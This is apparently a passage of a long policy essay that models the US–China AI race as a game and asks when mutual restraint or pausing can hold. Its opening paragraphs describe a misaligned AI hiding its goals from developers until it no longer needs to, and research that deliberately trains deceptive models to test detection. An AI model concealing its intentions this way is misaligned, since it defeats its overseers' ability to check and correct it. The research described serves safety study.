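The same method may fail if a model hides its intentions. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable, misaligned AI might realise that its goals differed from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needed to. The developers could then spend months improving its test results without making it safer. They might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. For these reasons he thinks that a few months would probably not be enough and that people working without AI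 would probably need more than a decade.

Researchers can try to study this kind of deception by creating it deliberately. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes training models to behave deceptively, testing ways to detect or remove the deception, and hoping that the same methods work on a model that has become deceptive on its own. The results may not carry over if the two kinds of model are too different. With more time, researchers could test more kinds of models and check which results hold across all of them, but they would still be uncertain about a model unlike any they had tested.

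The best hope for making a lot of progress on safety during a short lead is to have AI do the research. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. A leader only a few months ahead would have far less time and would first have to establish that its AI researchers were trustworthy.

People would also have to check the results. Suppose a safety project takes people 12 months, six for research and six for checking. If AI does the research ten times as fast but people still do all the checking, the project takes 6.6 months. Even infinitely fast research would leave six months of checking. AI could do some of the checking too, but a developer that did not yet trust its models would have to be careful about letting them approve one another's work.

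This limit matters most for research that is hard to judge. A model can run an experiment with a clear score thousands of times, but deciding whether the experiment measures the right thing takes judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, which suggests that current models are still weak at this kind of work. They could improve quickly, but models that are better at safety research will probably also be better at making AI more capable.

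Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of how much extra time might reduce the risk. If ten extra years accounted for the whole difference between 75 and 7 per cent, the risk would halve about every 35 months, instead of every six months as in the example. With W at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, a three-month delay would barely break even, and a six-month delay would raise the expected loss from 0.42 to 0.51.

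The first months could be worth much more than this average because a developer can start with the flaws that are easiest to find and fix. They could be worth less if known methods do not work on much more capable systems.

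## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A country that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would have to fall behind, but each would need to believe that the other was keeping its word. Whether an agreement to slow down could hold depends on how each country ranks four outcomes: both slow down, neither does, only it does, or only its rival does.

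| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Racing alone | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Racing alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Holding back alone | Holding back alone |

The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game differ only in how each country ranks its two best outcomes, which are racing while its rival holds back and both countries holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Both countries know this, so a promise to stop is worthless unless breaking it is punished. In a coordination game, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back.

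The danger of both countries racing does not by itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for a possible catastrophe by lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but a country whose rival holds back still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back too. Their doubts about a decisive advantage make the country indifferent between those two choices. In a coordination game, it would do worse by racing alone than by holding back with its rival.

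### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows how large the danger has to be. In the model, one of two countries will develop AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both go carefully or both go fast, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either goes fast.

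1. If both go carefully, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B.
2. A country that goes fast alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c.
3. Going fast has raised its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c.
4. If the rival is already going fast, the country pays c whatever it does. Going fast still gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), now at no extra cost.

Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

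(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the cost c is larger than this threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium too. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table gives a country's expected payoffs for one value of c below 1.6 and one above it.

| Outcome for the country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go carefully | 6 | 6 |
| It goes fast alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both go fast | 5 | 3 |
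| It goes carefully alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When the expected harm from a catastrophe, c, is 1, cheating on a careful rival gives a payoff of 6.6, compared with 6 for not cheating. When c is 3, cheating gives only 4.6. The value of c is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by its probability. If that harm would be 32, for example, c reaches 1.6 once going fast brings a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

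Above the threshold, restraint is possible, but it depends on how confident a country is that its rival will also be careful. With these payoffs, going fast always gains a country 1.6, but it adds the cost c only if the rival is careful. Going carefully is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival is careful exceeds 1.6/c. Just above the threshold, a country has to be almost certain of its rival. The required chance falls to about 53 per cent at a cost of 3 and 10 per cent at a cost of 16.

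### Profits before AGI arrives

Countries can change their speed during the race, and their companies earn money long before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues therefore also consider a game with many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, both countries collect an interim return and play again. Let C be the return to each country when both are careful, and F the return to a country that goes fast alone.

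If each country picks one speed and sticks to it, there are on average p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (C − F) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.9, which gives nine rounds of interim returns. With c at 1, racing alone is worth 0.6 more than restraint when AGI arrives, but restraint can still hold if careful development earns about 0.07 more per round. With c at 3, restraint would hold in the single-round game, but here it fails if fast development earns over about 0.16 more per round. Small differences in profit can decide whether restraint holds because they add up over many rounds.

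At present, moving fast is probably more profitable than being cautious. Anthropic thinks it lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos for a few months, and customers rarely see the risk that a delay removes. An accident that frightened customers away from hasty developers could make caution more profitable.

Countries can also react to each other. Suppose both go carefully until one of them speeds up, after which both go fast for good. A cheat then has an advantage only until its rival responds. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition for restraint becomes

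c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With c at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. The same value of c was too low to sustain restraint in the single-round game. The threat of a race deters cheating because a state that cheats is unlikely to get AGI during its brief advantage, and then faces a dangerous race that it has no better chance of winning than before.

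A round in this model is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. If AI progress became fast enough for a country to break its promise and build AGI within that time, the threat of punishment would deter nobody. Restraint would also break down if both countries knew which round was the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would cheat in that round because neither would fear punishment afterward. They would then have no reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the first.

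### How likely doom has to be

Restraint in the RAND model means building AGI carefully. In the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, it means not building superintelligence at all. If neither side builds it, both get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gets W, the value of winning, and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, which has probability q, both get D, the negative value of doom.

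A side that builds alone expects

(1 − q)W − q|D|

where |D| is the size of the loss. It prefers a mutual pause, which is worth 0, if q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W. That simplifies to

q > W/(W + |D|)

| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom above which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

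The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is right only if winning is worth more than avoiding doom. Most people probably consider the death of everyone they know much worse than winning is good, so a chance of 10 per cent or less could be enough to deter them.

How much a country would suffer by losing does not affect this threshold, because neither country can lose during a mutual pause. In the RAND model, AGI arrives even if both countries are careful, so one can still lose. A country that greatly fears losing has a low B in that model, which raises the threshold and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. An agreement to stop therefore has an advantage over an agreement only to be careful, because a complete stop removes the fear of losing for as long as both sides keep to it.

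But the fear of losing still affects how much each side must trust the other. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and its chance is 20 per cent, twice the threshold. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a side should pause if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, it must be at least 80 per cent sure. Ash's worry about a rival that secretly builds first therefore makes a weak agreement much less attractive, though it does not make agreement impossible.

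The post also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. If superintelligence would cure diseases everywhere, the losing side might suffer little. Suppose that losing without doom is no worse than a pause, and that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Below a doom risk of about 5 per cent, both sides would then rather race than have neither build it, so they would not want an agreement to stop. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds that leaders might hope superintelligence would let them live far longer. If that doubled the value of winning, the doom risk needed to make a side hold back would rise from 10 to 18 per cent.

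### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the argument for racing using its own assumptions. People who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence usually accept the first two steps below, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the rest follow.

1. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
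2. States understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A state that saw its rival about to succeed would therefore consider its own survival at stake. It might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
4. If the project did succeed, a system able to defeat every army would also be able to destroy its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to emerge from very rapid progress, since otherwise other states could keep up, and rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control it.
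5. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government. An American victory might then end the democracy it was meant to protect.
6. Each state therefore prefers that nobody builds superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

The war in step 3 is hard to avoid without giving up another part of the argument. If China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States would not need to race it. The United States could try to hide its project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off from attacking if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare lead time to use on safety. If Chinese spies could penetrate the US project, they would help China keep up, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

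Katzke and Futerman illustrate their conclusion with a coordination game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

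Another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead, since a 10 per cent risk is lower than a 20 per cent risk. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

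The required trust differs so much because racing alone is only a fifth as good as mutual restraint in the first example, but 90 per cent as good in the second. The argument therefore depends on the combined risk of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. If these dangers together gave an American project a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the United States would need to be only 50 per cent sure that China would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman show that the case for racing implies these dangers, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

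The danger in step 5 is also the least likely to deter the people who make the decision. A president or general who expected to command the system might see that power as a reason to build it. The argument assumes each state has a single interest in survival, but here the leader's interest may conflict with the country's.

The threat of an attack may not encourage restraint either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root includes a growing shared risk from misuse, misalignment and the spread of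 AGI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a possible attack gives states a reason for restraint, while Root argues that it creates instability. Both may be right, because a state that fears an attack might stop its project, hurry to finish it, or strike first. The shared danger of AGI is a better basis for an agreement than the fear of attack, since a state cannot escape that danger by attacking sooner.

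### Once a race has begun

According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even that shared danger will not stop countries that are already racing. A country in Tan's model is ready to deploy AGI and believes that its rival will do so if it waits. Let s be the chance that the AGI is safe, V the value of deploying it first and I the cost of doing so. If the loser gets nothing, the choice is between

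- deploying first, which is worth sV − (1 − s)|D| − I;
- letting the rival deploy, which is worth −(1 − s)|D|.

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − s)|D|, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The country deploys if V is greater than I/s, however bad a catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a country loses 1 by deploying it and 20 in a catastrophe. The country will deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it can expect to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where deploying is worse than if nobody deployed but better than letting the rival do it. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100, the region would extend from 1.25 to 26.25, so the greater danger would make more deployments harmful without preventing any of them.

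Fear of catastrophe can even make a country deploy AGI sooner. If a country thinks its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, it sees deploying first as a way to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe is a loss of 20, that reduction is worth 2, more than the cost of deployment, so the country would go first even if winning brought it nothing. Both rivals can believe this about each other. Tan gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to what he considered the badly aligned AI of OpenAI and Google.

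This is a serious warning about the last stage of a race, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible. Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither country deploys, which makes sense only when a country is sure its rival will deploy. An agreement is meant to prevent that belief. Tan accepts that the RAND model covers an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race.

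Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too. In July 2025 they did not think a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. American officials have become more involved since then, but Chinese companies still release many of their best models with open weights.

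The harm also cancels out only if both countries' systems are equally dangerous. If the rival would need another year before it could deploy and would use that year to make its AGI safer, letting the rival deploy first would reduce the risk.

### If the careful country wins

The models differ on what happens when one country proceeds carefully, the other races, and the careful one wins. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries still suffer the full harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A racing country that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses and still wins causes none.

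In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, too, only the winner can cause doom. A side that pauses builds nothing, so it cannot win, and pausing gives it no protection against a rival that builds. In Tan's model, no winner is more careful than another, because the risk of deploying at a given moment is the same whoever deploys. Katzke and Futerman argue that some of the danger comes before anybody wins, because a war could start over the project.

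The assumption about who causes the cost c can change which game the countries are playing. The table uses the RAND example (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3) and varies only that assumption.

| When both countries pay | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| c if either goes fast | c below 1.6 | c above 1.6 | Never |
| c only if a country that went fast wins | c below 2.3 | c from 2.3 to 5.3 | c above 5.3 |
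| c for each country that goes fast | c below 1.6 | Never | c above 1.6 |

In the second row, going fast alone is less dangerous than in the RAND model, because the careful rival still has a 30 per cent chance of winning and preventing the harm. The harm therefore has to be greater before restraint can hold. But that chance also gives caution some value against a reckless rival. If the harm exceeds 5.3, a country should go carefully even if it is certain that its rival will not.

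In the third row, two reckless countries are twice as dangerous as one. A country that speeds up adds c to the danger whatever its rival does, so its best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the rival to do. The third row is the most plausible if a dangerous system can do great harm wherever it is built and whether or not it is the first. The second row is more plausible if the first superintelligence could prevent every later one from causing harm.

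All three rows support the claim that a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint possible. The claim that a country must race if its rival does is much less secure, because only the first row supports it at every level of danger.

### What leaders believe

Countries act on their leaders' beliefs about the danger, which may be far from the truth. President Trump has called AI companies' warnings a hoax. If he puts the risk near zero, he is in a prisoner's dilemma at best. In the RAND model, if the harm is exactly zero, mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing, so he would have no reason to want an agreement.

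Some people close to the technology are far more worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman says only that it is "not zero". Xi Jinping has also mentioned loss of control in a speech, though it is hard to know how much that influences Chinese policy. Company heads do not decide whether their countries race, so their estimates show only that well-informed people can think the risk is high enough for restraint to make sense.

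Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the AI safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share test results. But Trump has since withdrawn that requirement. An agreement to hold back might have to last for many years, and a government's official concern can disappear after an election.

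A leader may take the risk seriously and still care more about winning. If he values winning twice as much as avoiding doom, restraint can hold only if the chance of doom is above 67 per cent. A leader who mainly dreads defeat is easier to persuade, because a pause he trusts also protects him from losing.

When two countries disagree about the danger, the less worried one can cause both to race. Suppose American leaders rate the danger at 1 in the RAND example and Chinese leaders rate it at 3. The United States will race whatever China does. China would have kept an agreement with a careful rival, but it expects the United States to race, so it races too.

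Two governments that both fear AGI can still end up racing if neither knows that the other is afraid. If American leaders privately feared AGI but kept calling the danger a hoax, China could reasonably expect them to cheat. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation requires the two countries to share information about the risks as well as check that each is keeping its promises. An American president who wanted China to hold back would first have to convince its leaders that he feared AGI himself.

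## When the leader would pause but the follower would not

A country that is well ahead may be willing to slow down even if its rival keeps racing, but the rival may see the slowdown as its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the gap between two states can vary.

### A race with a leader and a follower

Each state decides once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. Its best choice depends on five quantities:

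- Δ, the gap, is how far the leader's capability exceeds the follower's.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as one's own) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, the uncertainty, is how much luck affects who wins.
- s, the safety level, is the chance that a state's AI stays under control if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

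A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C if either causes a catastrophe. As in the Armstrong model, safety reduces capability, so pausing sets a state back by 0.15. If pausing delayed a state by six months, a capability gap of 0.2 would be an eight-month lead.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

The leader's chance is 50 per cent with no gap and 73 per cent when Δ and σ are both 0.2. If the leader pauses alone, its effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and its chance falls to 56 per cent.

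Whether a state should pause depends on C. Let Q be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C > W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C > sW(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

Q is 1 − P for the leader and P for the follower, so these formulas give four thresholds. The table shows them for W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

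| Gap | Leader, if the follower pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader pauses | Follower, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 2.94 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 2.10 | 4.58 |

As the gap grows, the leader's thresholds fall because racing endangers a win it would probably get anyway. The follower's thresholds rise because it would probably lose if it were careful, so extra speed helps it more than extra safety. A negative threshold means the leader would pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing.

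Roussel and colleagues name the four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, as in a coordination game.
- **Subversion:** only the leader pauses.

### How a longer lead changes the outcome

When W is 1, a C of 1 means that a catastrophe is worse than losing by the same amount that winning is better than losing. A C of 2 makes a catastrophe worse than losing by twice that amount.

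| Gap | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trust decides | Trust decides |
| 0.1 | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
| 0.4 | Only the leader pauses | Only the leader pauses |

With no gap, a C of 1 lies between 0.76 and 2.16, so each state should pause only if it expects the other to. At a gap of 0.2, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, because 1 is more than 0.70, but the follower should race, because 1 is less than 1.57. If C is 2, the follower should also pause once it knows the leader will.

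A longer lead can therefore let the leader pause while making the follower less willing to do so. A short lead may be worse than none, because it can make the follower race while being too small for the leader to pause alone. When C is 1, this happens at gaps between about 0.06 and 0.15, and both race. If pausing meant a six-month delay, those gaps would be leads of roughly two to six months.

The leader starts to pause alone at a gap of 0.15, which is almost exactly how much lead it loses by pausing. This agrees with Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But when C is 2, the leader pauses alone at a gap of just over 0.02, even though a follower that kept racing would then probably win. Amodei's limit therefore depends on how bad a leader thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

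The next table shows what each combination of choices would mean at a gap of 0.2 if C is 1.

| Choices | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 73% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the leader pauses | 56% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Only the follower pauses | 85% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 73% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

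A leader that pauses alone more than halves the chance of a catastrophe but barely improves its own payoff. The follower gains only 0.04 by racing against a leader that has paused, so the leader could persuade it to pause too by promising it just over 5 per cent of the prize on that condition. An unconditional share would have to be about 22 per cent, because the follower could take it and race anyway.

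The follower also has less to gain from racing when it is very far behind. At a gap of 0.6, racing would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 10 per cent, a gain worth only 0.02. The model leaves out the money a state spends on racing. If racing cost the follower 0.03, it would still race at a gap of 0.2 but not at 0.6. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A lead of several months may still leave the follower something to gain by racing.

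### What a lone pause would cost the United States

In the model, a follower keeps its full speed when the leader pauses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. If this halved the ground the leader lost by pausing, from 0.15 to 0.075, the follower would have less reason to race. At a gap of 0.2, its threshold would fall from 1.57 to 0.52, and both states would pause when C is 1.

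Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down alone without falling behind China because its real advantage is in computing power. He puts that advantage at 9 to 1, lower than the Institute for Progress's estimate of 16 to 1. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that had used up its lead time on safety work could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with only some of its own chips.

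Parrack also points out that rushing has not always saved time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might take no longer.

However, Parrack discusses a milder measure than a pause, in which American companies would cap the computing power they spend on research but keep selling AI. His case would also be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

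### When waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues call their pause a moratorium, but in their model somebody always builds superintelligence. Pausing alone is worthwhile in the model because, even with no gap between the states, the one that pauses has a 32 per cent chance of winning, and no catastrophe follows if it does.

In a real moratorium, a state that paused would build nothing and could not win, so no value of C could justify pausing alone. Two states could still pause together, but only if they trusted each other.

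Tan reaches a similar conclusion about the last stage of a race. He starts from the theory of real options, which puts a value on being able to delay an investment. A firm that is unsure whether a new factory will be profitable can wait and learn more before it spends money it cannot recover. The worse a mistake would be, the more the firm should value waiting.

Waiting should be valuable for AGI too, because it leaves time for safety research. Tan assumes that after t years of research the chance of safe AGI is

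s = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is how quickly the research succeeds. If λ is 0.5, the chance is 39 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after two. But a state that expects its rival to deploy in the meantime ignores the cost of a catastrophe, which it faces either way. With V as the prize, I as the cost of deployment and f as the loser's share of the prize, it deploys first if

V > I / ((1 − 2f)s)

In the earlier example, where s was 0.8, I was 1 and the loser got nothing, the threshold was a prize of 1.25.

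Tan contrasts such a race with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides not to launch a first strike can keep the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In a race to AGI, holding back does not stop the other side. In a shorter article for the Lowy Institute, Tan concludes that building more chips and bigger models will not create stability, and that trust alone cannot stop the race.

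### What would make waiting worthwhile again

Tan's main remedies change what a state gains by going first. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the example would double from 1.25 to 2.5. If the loser received half, neither state would gain anything by deploying first. Tan compares these thresholds with the prize that would justify the risk to both states together. If each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe, that prize is 11.25, and the loser's share would have to be 44 per cent to prevent deployment for a smaller prize.

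The other financial remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the loss one state would suffer in a catastrophe, or 40 in the example. He acknowledges that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage deployment.

But his formula does not match his description. Under the formula, the developer loses its deposit only if its AGI proves unsafe, while in the description it loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. A deposit of 8 under the described rule would have the same effect as one of 40 under the formula. Enforcement is the harder problem, since no authority can make the United States or China hand over the money.

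Inspections could also make waiting worthwhile again. If a leader can confirm that its rival is far from ready, it can spend time on safety without fear of losing. But the follower might learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system. Roussel and colleagues find much the same split between leader and follower, and Tan would combine inspections with a shared prize to reduce it.

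Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It might convince states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect their choice. His conclusion is too strong even within that model, because a disaster would probably also make states less confident that their own AGI was safe. If that confidence, s, fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize needed to justify deployment would double from 1.25 to 2.5.

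Tan lets the value of AGI change randomly over time, but his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so he does not work out how long a state should wait. The model by Roussel and colleagues fits better for now, because neither country has reached the last stage of the race and a state can still change how safe the winner will be.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 15 per cent risk in that model is only loosely based on evidence. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for extinction are often around 5 per cent, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. These estimates are for AI in general, but the figure in the model should be the added risk from racing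 instead of pausing.

The threshold depends heavily on the risk from racing. If racing were just as fast but carried a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for a mutual pause with no gap would rise from 0.76 to 4.28. Pausing may carry some risk too. If racing carried a 15 per cent risk and pausing 5 per cent, the threshold would be 1.51.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures luck, because the formulas always produce a winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but representing that would require a fourth outcome, in which nobody wins. If σ falls to 0.1, the thresholds with no gap rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide the race.

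They acknowledge that a single choice is unrealistic. A leader could pause, watch the follower and resume if its lead became too small, which would make pausing alone less risky than the model suggests. The leader might also pause only until further safety work was worth less than beating its rival.

So far, the two states have also agreed about the danger. Suppose the gap is 0.2. If both estimate C at 0.5, both race, and if both estimate it at 2, both pause. But if the leader estimates it at 0.5 and the follower at 2, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. A credible promise from the follower could then persuade the leader to pause, even if the leader's view of the danger stays the same.

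The assumption that the race ends with one winner makes racing look safer than it may be. If a state that races and loses still builds its own system, with the same 15 per cent risk, then at a gap of 0.2 the follower's threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.57 to 0.69, because racing is now dangerous even if the follower loses. The leader's threshold for pausing alone falls from 0.70 to 0.39, so both would pause when C is 1.

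### Are leaders becoming more afraid?

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which brings a moratorium closer. Besides the government measures of 2023 and 2024, they cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll from that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. A single poll cannot show a trend, and neither the public nor researchers decide whether states race. Roussel and colleagues concede that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

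Events in 2026 are better evidence that leaders are paying attention. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026). Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. At that summit in Washington, Xi said AI should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

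Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. In September he dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same speech he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle the technology. The US and Chinese presidents also agreed that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

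American companies have gone further than their government. OpenAI temporarily suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Together with Anthropic's delay, this is the closest the leader has come to pausing alone.

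Chinese companies did not follow the call to slow down. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that they released 16 models in one month, and that a DeepSeek engineer rejected the call because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. On 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals.

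This looks like Subversion, but Chinese leaders may still fear the risks of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has warned that AI may go beyond human control and needs monitoring. Many in China do not believe that the United States wants to slow down. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that the foreign ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading "threat narratives". Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) think both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

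A follower that expects the leader to keep racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. At a gap of 0.2, its threshold for C is 3.63 instead of 1.57. Chinese leaders could therefore put C at 3, believe everything Amodei says about the danger, and still refuse to slow down as long as Trump promises to win.

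## What an agreement between states would need

Chinese and American leaders who feared AGI would each want proof that the other country was slowing down. An agreement could provide that proof if both governments took the danger seriously, set a limit precise enough to write down, could check that the other side was keeping to it, and could respond to cheating before the cheater won the race.

### Agreeing on the danger and the limit

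The two governments can disagree about AI in general and still fear some of the same outcomes. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, discusses these shared fears in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND produced with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. Both would suffer if terrorists stole a frontier model, or if a public model explained how to make a biological weapon. Brundage compares this with nuclear weapons, where each country would rather its rival kept its arsenal secure, apart from a few extreme cases.

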